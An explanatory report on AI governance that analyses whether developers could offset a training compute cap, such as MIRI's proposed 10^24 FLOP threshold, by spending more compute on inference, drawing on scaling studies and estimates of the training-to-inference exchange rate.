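# Shifting AI capability gains from training to inference under a training compute cap

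## What would a training cap limit, and what would it leave open?

A training compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. People who propose such caps want to slow AI development, usually because they fear that systems far more capable than today's would escape human control. The idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed versions. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans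 large training runs worldwide, possibly for decades.

A training compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, but not the computation used to run it, called inference. Since late 2024, developers have shown that a model can give much better answers if it computes for longer on each question. A developer under a legal cap could move chips from training to inference. How useful the cap is depends on how much the developer would gain by doing so.

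### From raw text to an answer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025 for anyone to download, went through the usual stages of training. Developers of such models start by collecting a huge amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a sequence, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but handles requests badly.

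Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The Nvidia H100, the standard chip for comparing AI computing capacity, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a single H100 some 160 years at full speed. Developers finish in weeks or months by running thousands of chips together.

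Post-training covers all the training after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to favour whatever scored well. These tasks often have a checkable result, such as a maths problem. This stage produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help them break a problem up and correct mistakes. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and gpt-oss-120b is also one.

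Developers seldom publish how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training, but estimates for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek give a rough idea. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, including V3's training. The difference suggests that the conversion took roughly 10^24 FLOP, though rounding in both figures makes this imprecise.

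Inference is running the trained model to answer a user's question. The model writes its reply one token at a time, with a new round of arithmetic for each. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the size of gpt-oss-120b as 117 billion parameters, of which only 5.1 billion are used to produce any one token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter, so a token takes about 10^10 FLOP and a 500-token reply about 5 × 10^12. If the user turns up the reasoning effort and the model writes 20,000 tokens of working first, the same question takes about forty times as much compute. The model would have to write about 500 trillion tokens before its answers had used as many operations as its training. A billion people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in fifty days.

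Inference can take a large part of a developer's chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate of 44% for OpenAI, from a time when the company had around 500,000 AI chips. Much of the rest goes to experiments that never become products. A model's quoted training compute normally covers only the final run, as *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* makes explicit. Its publisher, Epoch AI, a non-profit that keeps the main public databases on AI compute, put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A cap on the size of one run would not limit that spending unless a single experiment were large enough to exceed the cap.

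### Why compute became the thing to regulate

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do. However, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and finding out afterward that a model is dangerous might be too late. A developer can calculate training compute beforehand from the number of chips and the days it will have them, and an inspector can check the calculation. The MIRI draft uses this calculation to determine which chips need monitoring. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) unmonitored, because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

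AI chips are also expensive and specialised, and few organisations own many of them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and a site that large is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but expect that finding sites below 100 would be quite difficult.

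The remaining reason is that capability has risen with compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and more compute has consistently led to better performance. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold saving. If the requirement kept falling, a fixed threshold would allow a more capable model every year, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

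Reasoning models also complicate the relation between training compute and capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of that difference presumably comes from compute used after pretraining, both for reinforcement learning and for generating each answer. Scher and colleagues see the gains from scaling inference as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs, but they expect their agreement to suffice if governments adopt it soon.

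### Three different limits

"Compute cap" can mean at least three rules, and a developer would respond to each differently.

The MIRI draft proposes a ban on any single training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China must consent in writing before training starts. Runs below 10^22 are unrestricted. A separate limit bans post-training runs above 10^23. Scher and colleagues intend it for models that existed before the agreement, of which between 50 and 100 had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many of those are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop large modifications.

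Training gpt-oss-120b took five times the compute these rules allow. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took a ninth as much, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it could be trained with approval.

The largest training runs reported so far used far more compute than the Strict Threshold, about 500 times more for xAI's Grok 4 and nearly 1,000 times more for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) recounts a newer figure from The New York Times, which put Astra's training at nearly 10^27 operations in October 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

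The cap would return training runs to roughly the scale of 2022, since at fivefold growth a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes a little over four years. The resulting models would still be well ahead of 2022's, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold each year. Over four years that comes to about a hundredfold, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with current methods might match one of 10^26 FLOP with 2022 methods.

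Under a cap on single training runs, a developer may still train any number of models below the limit and run its existing models on as many chips as it can buy. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which inference does not change. A developer could therefore use extra inference to run small new models for longer, or to run Astra and its contemporaries. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control both training and inference, and that controls on inference would be more invasive.

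The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy scenarios, has suggested capping the share of a company's chips that goes to research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government require AI companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to inference for outside users and at least 25% to safety research whose code and outputs they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. Auditors inside the companies would check the split. A developer could still train a model of any size that fits into its remaining share, and could sell as much inference as it likes.

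The remaining share can still provide a lot of compute. For a company with a fleet the size of Colossus 2, 5% is 75,000 H100-equivalents, which at half their rated speed would complete about 10^27 FLOP in a year, as much as Astra took. But that run would occupy the whole share for the year, leaving no chips in it for experiments. A share cap therefore slows research without setting a ceiling, and it loosens as the fleet grows. Lifland and colleagues want the government to keep measuring capabilities and adjust the percentages.

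A cap on chip production would work further upstream, by limiting how much computing capacity manufacturers may add to the world's stock in a given period. That stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The MIRI draft does not cap production. Under it, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop only at plants where they could not do so. Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of decommissioning existing chips and their supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. Under a production cap alone, a developer could still use existing chips for anything, including pooling them for one enormous training run.

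### The 2026 debate

No binding cap of any of these kinds is in force. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to binding rules on frontier models. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them adversarially, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*), but none of these duties limits how much a company may train.

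The argument over slowing AI development reached the industry in 2026. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its model improvements. He proposed taking enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than halting development. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate.

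Within days, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). According to Hsiao, the executive behind the pacing proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and they conclude that a halt has to be global. Lifland and colleagues answer that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and less advanced algorithms to steal. That seems right, but the effect fades as the gap closes, since a company that has caught up has little left to copy. The argument therefore supports a short domestic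 slowdown better than a long one.

Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their plan: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, inspections that could leak secrets, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept that the political will for it is missing.

Even with the political will, a training cap might fail to hold capabilities down. Ruiloba Portilla, writing as a fellow of MIRI's governance programme, discusses two ways around a cap described by the philosopher Toby Ord. A developer could run a permitted model for longer on each task. It could also use long, compute-heavy inference to produce high-quality training data, then train a better model of the same size on that data. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer taking the first route would need about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute,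 and that there are limits to how far this exchange can go.

Two questions remain open. The larger is how much of the lost capability, if any, developers under a training cap could recover by such means. The other is whether a cap on chip production would also restrict the use of AI, which needs chips just as training does. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level. If most of that fall comes from getting more work out of each chip, a production cap could restrict the training of new models while the use of existing ones kept growing.

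## How much training compute can inference replace?

The exchange rate between training and inference is the factor by which inference compute must rise to keep performance constant when training compute falls tenfold. For example, if a cap forced a developer to train a model on 10^24 FLOP instead of the planned 10^25, an exchange rate of 5 would mean that the smaller model needed five times as much compute on each question to match the larger one. A training cap would be easy to get around at that rate, but nearly impossible to get around at a rate of 100,000.

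### A curve of constant performance

A graph can show the tradeoff between training and inference, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per question on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A curve on this graph shows every combination of the two that just reaches a given level of performance, such as 70% on a science exam. The curve slopes down to the right because a model trained with more compute needs less inference to get the same score.

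For the middle of the curve, Epoch AI uses the rule that a developer who divides training compute by x must multiply inference compute by x^c to get the same output. This part of the graph is a straight line with steepness c, and the exchange rate is 10^c. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so the exchange rate would be around 10.

The rule fails at both ends of the curve. At high training compute, the curve flattens because even a very well-trained model needs some compute to produce an answer. Epoch AI points out that nothing can produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. At low training compute, the curve is almost vertical because, beyond some point, more inference hardly helps a poorly trained model. The curve looks like an L with a sloping corner, and a developer can swap one kind of compute for the other only in that corner.

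The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows why the left side is so steep. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, twenty tries succeed 64% of the time. A weaker model with p at 0.5% needs 200 tries to do about as well, so ten times the inference makes up for a model that is ten times less likely to succeed. But extra tries don't help on a problem where p is zero. If a model has a 10% chance on half the problems in an exam and no chance on the rest, its average chance is again 5%, but twenty tries raise its score only to 44%, and a million tries would leave it at 50%.

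Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the tradeoff between training and inference compute for the game of Hex. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so Jones could vary the inference compute by changing the size of the search, from one position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to one position.

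### The first estimates for language models

Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) first stated the idea in general form in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They collected techniques that shift compute between training and inference and estimated how much each could shift before it stopped working.

The standard recipe for pretraining, known as Chinchilla, uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. A developer can instead train a smaller model on far more text ("overtraining"). This takes more compute in training but less when the model is run, since the compute per token rises with the number of parameters. Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, has a similar effect. Repeated sampling instead increases inference compute. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer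 or a program picks the best. How far this goes depends on whether answers are easy to check, as they are for a computer program that has to pass a set of tests.

The ranges below come from the summary of estimates in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The last column follows from the other two.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Exchange rate |
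|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16-fold | 5-fold | about 4 |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | about 10 |
| Tree search, as in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold | about 10 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 100 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

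As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Combining techniques would save less than the sum of their separate savings, because some of them save compute in the same way. Overtraining and pruning, for instance, both shrink the model. They thought combinations could save perhaps two or three orders of magnitude in all.

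A developer under a training cap would have to use the first two rows in reverse, which saves a lot of training compute for relatively little extra inference. A company that has been overtraining its models 16-fold could go back to the standard recipe, train a larger model on much less text, and get the same quality with about five times the inference. Many developers now train small models for a long time, so they could make this trade before turning to less favorable ones, but it works only once.

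Villalobos and Atkinson's table has no range for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because in 2023 a model either did it or did not. Reasoning models have since made the amount of reasoning adjustable, and chain of thought is now the main way to use extra inference, which makes it the most important row in the table today.

A developer that expects to use a lot of inference compute can also overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula to 106 small language models that predicts the score from the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of attempts per question. They then compared models with equal training budgets and equal inference budgets. On a set of multi-step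 arithmetic questions, the best model from the standard recipe had 901 million parameters, so the inference budget allowed only one attempt per question, and it solved 18.4%. The best overtrained model had 37 million parameters, which allowed 27 attempts, and it solved 57.9%. Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests.

Taken at face value, this means a developer can get more out of a training run within the cap by planning for many attempts at each question. It is also in tension with the trade-off in the previous paragraphs, since the best plan under a cap may be to keep the small model and sample it heavily. But Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a checker that makes no mistakes and uses no compute. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and on several of the tests even the best ones scored below 10%. It is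 unknown how well the result holds for models a hundred times larger.

### Dividing a budget between training and inference

Any developer with a limited number of chips faces this trade-off, with or without a cap, and Epoch AI worked out how it should divide its compute between training and inference. Suppose the exchange rate is 10 and a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it trained with 10 units instead, it could serve the same users equally well with 10 units of inference, and its total compute would fall from 101 units to 20.

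When a developer cuts training compute by 1%, inference compute has to rise by c% to maintain the same capability. At the cheapest mix, this small change should leave total spending the same, so training compute must equal c times inference compute. With an exchange rate of 10 (c = 1), the two should be equal, and with an exchange rate of 100 (c = 2), training should get two thirds of the total. Epoch AI concluded that neither kind of spending should be much larger than the other unless c is below about 0.1 or above about 10, and no value in the table is close to either threshold.

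The 44% estimate for inference at OpenAI is at least roughly right, though the argument leaves out experiments. Epoch AI notes that its conclusion could fail if a company has already pushed every technique as far as it can to reduce inference compute and demand keeps rising, because inference would then dominate the budget.

The same reasoning shows how much extra compute a training cap requires. Suppose a developer at the optimum uses 100 units for training and 100 for inference, with an exchange rate of 10. If a cap cuts its training to 10 units, it needs 1,000 units of inference to give the same users the same quality. The developer can still provide the old quality, but its total compute rises from 200 units to 1,010, about five times as much.

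### An estimate from current models

All of these exchange rates come from games, small models, or models from 2023 or earlier. Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure one for today's models, most of which use long chains of thought.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes each model's score on each benchmark and how many tokens the model wrote to get it. Ruiloba Portilla joined these records to Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute for four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla then sorted the models into bands by training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens, and averaged the ten best scores in each combination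 of bands. Connecting these averages gives one line per training band, showing how the score rises as models write more.

On all four benchmarks, models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To estimate how inference trades off against training compute, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens each training band needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The 10^25 band needed 111,300 tokens and the 10^24 band needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) and describes it as in line with Villalobos and Atkinson.

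Dividing the two token counts, 1.6 million by 111,300, gives a factor of 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude) rather than 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude). Rounding cannot explain the gap, since a factor of 25 would require about 2.8 million tokens. If the models in the two bands differed only about sevenfold in training compute, a full tenfold cut would require 25 times as many tokens, but Ruiloba Portilla describes no such adjustment and derives the 1.4 directly from the crossing points. The factor of 14 is safer to use because anyone can check it against the published counts.

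The method is too imprecise for the choice between 14 and 25 to matter much. Each training band covers a threefold range, so a model in the 10^24 band and one in the 10^25 band could differ by 3-fold to 30-fold in training compute. A 14-fold difference in tokens would imply an exchange rate of 200 if the training gap were 3-fold, and 6 if it were 30-fold. The averages of ten models presumably fall between these extremes.

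There are other reasons to treat the result as approximate:

- The points on a line belong to different models. The ones that reached 70% with few tokens may have been released at a different time from those that needed many, with different algorithms and different post-training. Nobody took one model and gave it 14 times as long.
- Tokens are a stand-in for compute, and a smaller model uses less compute for each token. Under the standard recipe, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. In that case 14 times the tokens is only about 4.5 times the compute.
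- A score of 70% is no longer high. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65% and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. An exchange rate at 70% need not hold at 96%.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are thin, that the training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and that the benchmarks lean toward science and mathematics. The data are also too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing over time. The analysis covers only single runs, so it leaves out repeated sampling, which has by far the longest range in the table above. It therefore probably understates what inference can do on problems whose answers are easy to check.

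Two other comparisons in the same study support the same conclusion. On the long-document test, models trained on 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match the score of models trained on 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which avoids some of the problems above because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model, with nine times the training compute, scored higher at every token budget, though its advantage varied widely between tasks.

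The estimates for quite different systems fall in a fairly narrow range: about 15 for Hex, 28 for repeated sampling with compute-intensive checking, and 10 to 25 for recent language models. Each estimate is weak on its own, so their agreement is the best reason to believe them.

### From 10^24 to 10^27

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives an example that looks much worse for training caps. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. The MIRI draft's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra was trained with roughly 10^27. If the example holds, a developer with enough chips could match Astra's performance with a legal model.

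The figure of 10,000 comes from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). To get a model's effective training compute, Ord adds 0.7 orders of magnitude for every order of magnitude of extra inference. Four orders of magnitude more inference therefore count as 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, or roughly three. Ord based the rule on work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, which suggested that ten times the inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining.

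Ruiloba Portilla presents the new data as weakening Ord's case, but the two agree on the exchange rate. Ord's rule implies that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 27 times as much inference, close to Ruiloba Portilla's stated 25. Offsetting three successive tenfold cuts would take about 3,000 times as much inference at an exchange rate of 14 and about 16,000 times as much at 25, and Ord's figure of 10,000 is between the two.

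The main disagreement is over how much training compute a developer can replace with inference. Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA figure covers one tenfold cut in training compute, from 10^25 to 10^24, at a score that the best models passed long ago. Ord's example needs three such cuts. In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla looked at, scores stopped improving past a certain number of tokens. If that happens before the third cut, more inference can't make up for the lost training compute, whatever the exchange rate. Only one technique in the table, repeated sampling with easily checked answers, spans three orders of magnitude of training compute, and it takes a millionfold increase in inference, a hundred times more than Ord's example allows.

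Ord acknowledges that current techniques often hit plateaus that no amount of compute can overcome, but expects developers to keep pushing the plateaus back. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. This is evidence that a model can be built to use that much, and the extra compute did improve o3's score. It does not show that the extra compute replaced three orders of magnitude of training compute, because OpenAI also trained the two models differently.

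The data support the claim that a 10^24 model can match a 10^25 model on a science exam if it writes 14 to 25 times as much. Matching Astra would take two more steps of the same size, and no one has measured either. Where a program can check the answers cheaply, the extra steps look possible but very expensive. Elsewhere, the plateaus make them doubtful.

### When the saving runs out

Even at an exchange rate of 14, replacing training with inference can reduce total compute, because training happens once and the extra inference is needed only when someone asks a question. A developer who cuts training from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and uses less compute overall until the extra inference across all questions exceeds that amount.

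GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If Ruiloba Portilla's token counts cover each question once, the larger model wrote about 560 tokens per question and the smaller one about 8,080, a difference of roughly 7,500. If each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, as it would for a model with 100 billion active parameters, the extra work is 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per question, or about a second and a half on an H100 at full speed. The training compute saved equals the extra inference compute for 6 billion questions.

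Some of these assumptions are shaky:

- Artificial Analysis may run each question more than once. The top score of 96.3% is impossible on a single pass through 198 questions, where 190 correct answers give 96.0% and 191 give 96.5%. If the token counts cover three passes, the break-even point triples to 18 billion.
- The calculation uses the same compute per token for both models. If the smaller model has a third of the parameters, the break-even point rises to about 23 billion.
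- With the stated exchange rate of 25 instead of 14, it falls to about 3 billion.

The answer also applies only to short exam questions. An agent that works for hours on a programming task writes far more than 8,000 tokens, so break-even comes after correspondingly fewer tasks.

None of this changes the main conclusion, because the number of questions varies between users by much more than a factor of ten. A laboratory that asks the smaller model a million hard questions uses about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP on the extra tokens, which is one six-thousandth of the training compute it saved and would take a thousand H100s under half an hour. If a chatbot has a billion users who each ask one such question a day, the extra tokens use up the saving on the sixth day and come to about sixty times the saving after a year.

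Even so, a large company could handle the second case, because the extra inference would keep about 17,000 H100s busy around the clock, a small part of a fleet like OpenAI's. But in Ord's example, with 10,000 times the inference, each question takes 5.6 million tokens and about 10^18 FLOP. A billion of those a day would occupy about 13 million H100s, nearly nine times the capacity of Colossus 2, and the extra inference would exceed the 10^27 FLOP saved in training within the first day.

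Jones suggests that inference takes so little compute for a single task because search during play only has to find a good move in one position. Training has to improve the program's play in every position it might meet. Someone who cares about only a few questions does not need most of the improvement from a large training run. Ord therefore expects the first threat to a training threshold to come from people who scale up inference, perhaps 100,000-fold, on a small number of important tasks. The same applies to misuse, since a person who wants to build a chemical weapon needs only a handful of good answers.

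Using more inference per task reduces the number of people a model can serve. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. If developers respond to a training cap by using more inference, the cap would therefore slow the spread of a capability more reliably than it would prevent the capability from existing.

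## What has extra inference achieved, and where does it stop helping?

An exchange rate between training and inference compute is an average over a whole exam, so it hides large differences between tasks. With enough inference, a small model outperforms one many times its size on some problems, but on others even ten thousand attempts don't help. The difference depends mostly on whether the model ever produces a correct answer and whether anyone can identify it among the wrong ones.

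### How developers use the extra compute

The simplest way to use extra inference is to have a reasoning model write a longer chain of thought. This helps because the model processes all the text so far before writing each new token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling.

Repeated sampling is also called parallel scaling. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. For questions with a short answer, a program can then choose among the results by voting, which means picking the answer that came up most often. OpenAI used such a vote for o3 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the resulting rating at 2727, roughly the level of the 200 best human competitors. OpenAI did not disclose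 how many attempts went into the vote. Instead of voting, developers can use a checker, either a program that runs the code or verifies the proof, or a second model (a "reward model") trained to score answers.

Tree search combines the sequential and parallel methods. In beam search, the model writes several versions of the first step of a solution, and a reward model scores each one. The software drops the weakest, the model writes several continuations of each remaining one, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Game-playing programs used tree search long before language models did. As Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second and judged them by hand-written rules. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it played better than any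 human while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

The newest method is a team of agents, meaning copies of a model that run in a loop and can use tools such as a code editor or a proof checker. One agent might split a problem into parts, while others work on the parts or look for mistakes. Unlike independent samples, a team's later attempts can build on earlier ones.

Extra inference came late to language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that early models' attempts were so poor that compute helped more in training, and that for many early uses, checking an answer was about as hard as producing one.

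### Why a hundred attempts may be no better than one

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. If it makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. But only about two of the 100 answers will be right, so choosing one at random still succeeds 2% of the time. The extra attempts help only if the developer has some way to recognise a right answer.

Voting doesn't help here either. If a single mistake turns up in 10% of attempts, it will beat the rarer correct answer nearly every time. Voting works when the correct answer is the most common one. If the correct answer comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer exceeds 15%, a vote over 100 attempts will almost always pick it.

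A checker can find rare correct answers, but only if it rejects nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer along with 5% of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts, it accepts about two correct answers and five wrong ones, so only 29% of the answers it accepts are correct. Making 1,000 attempts gives ten times as many of both, so the share stays at 29%. Raising it to 95% requires a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

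In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model also fixed more than one attempt with GPT-4o and cost less (29.6% for about $11 in total, compared with 24% for $39).

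Extra attempts helped much less on maths word problems, which have no automatic checker. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% (126 problems) with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers by voting, by reward model and by a combination of the two. Over the same increase in attempts, the share of problems for which the best method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% (53 problems).

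A better checker might recover many of the other 73. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on a simpler set of school maths problems, and found that over 90% reasoned validly. A good checker could therefore use the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Even programs are imperfect checkers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. The 56% also somewhat overstates what a programmer could expect, because it counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a newly reported bug usually has to first write a test that confirms the fix.

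Brown and colleagues also found that, for models from the same family, the curves of coverage against number of attempts had nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage, which bears directly on the exchange rate between training and inference. The exception was Pythia, a family of older models with little training on code. None of the Pythia models they tested, up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

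### A small model against one fourteen times its size

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied whether extra inference could substitute for a larger model, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 high-school competition problems, also from MATH. They had the model answer each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often it was right. Then they compared ways of using up to 256 attempts per problem.

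Beam search beat plain sampling when given few attempts but often fell behind when given many, because more searching turned up more wrong solutions that scored well with the reward model. Some of these ended with repetitive steps, and others were only a step or two long. More beam search lowered accuracy on the two easiest of the five difficulty groups and steadily raised it on the third and fourth. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

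Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers in sequence. Accuracy improved on average with each revision, but the model changed about 38% of its correct answers back to wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a reward model to select the best answer in the chain. Choosing the right method for each level of difficulty matched the accuracy of plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

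The comparison with a larger model holds total compute constant. Suppose pretraining a small model takes X FLOP and generating all the answers it will ever give takes Y. A model with M times the parameters needs M(X + Y) in total. A developer who keeps the small model can use the difference on inference, which allows M + (M − 1)X/Y times as much compute per answer. If the larger model has 14 times the parameters, that is about 260 times as much when the small model will write 16% as many tokens in use as it read in pretraining. It is 16 times as much when the small model will write 22 times as many tokens as it read.

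With a large inference allowance, the small model beat the larger one on easy and medium problems and some of the hard ones, but with a small allowance it led only on the easy ones. The larger model did better on the hardest problems with either allowance.

The comparison put the larger model at a disadvantage because it answered each question only once, with no extra inference. Snell and colleagues also left out the compute for the 2,048 answers used to determine each problem's difficulty. But equal total compute is the wrong basis for comparison for a developer under a training cap, who can't train the larger model and may use any amount of inference on the smaller one. What matters then is whether the smaller model can eventually solve the problem. It had some prospect of doing so on four of the five groups of problems and almost none on the last.

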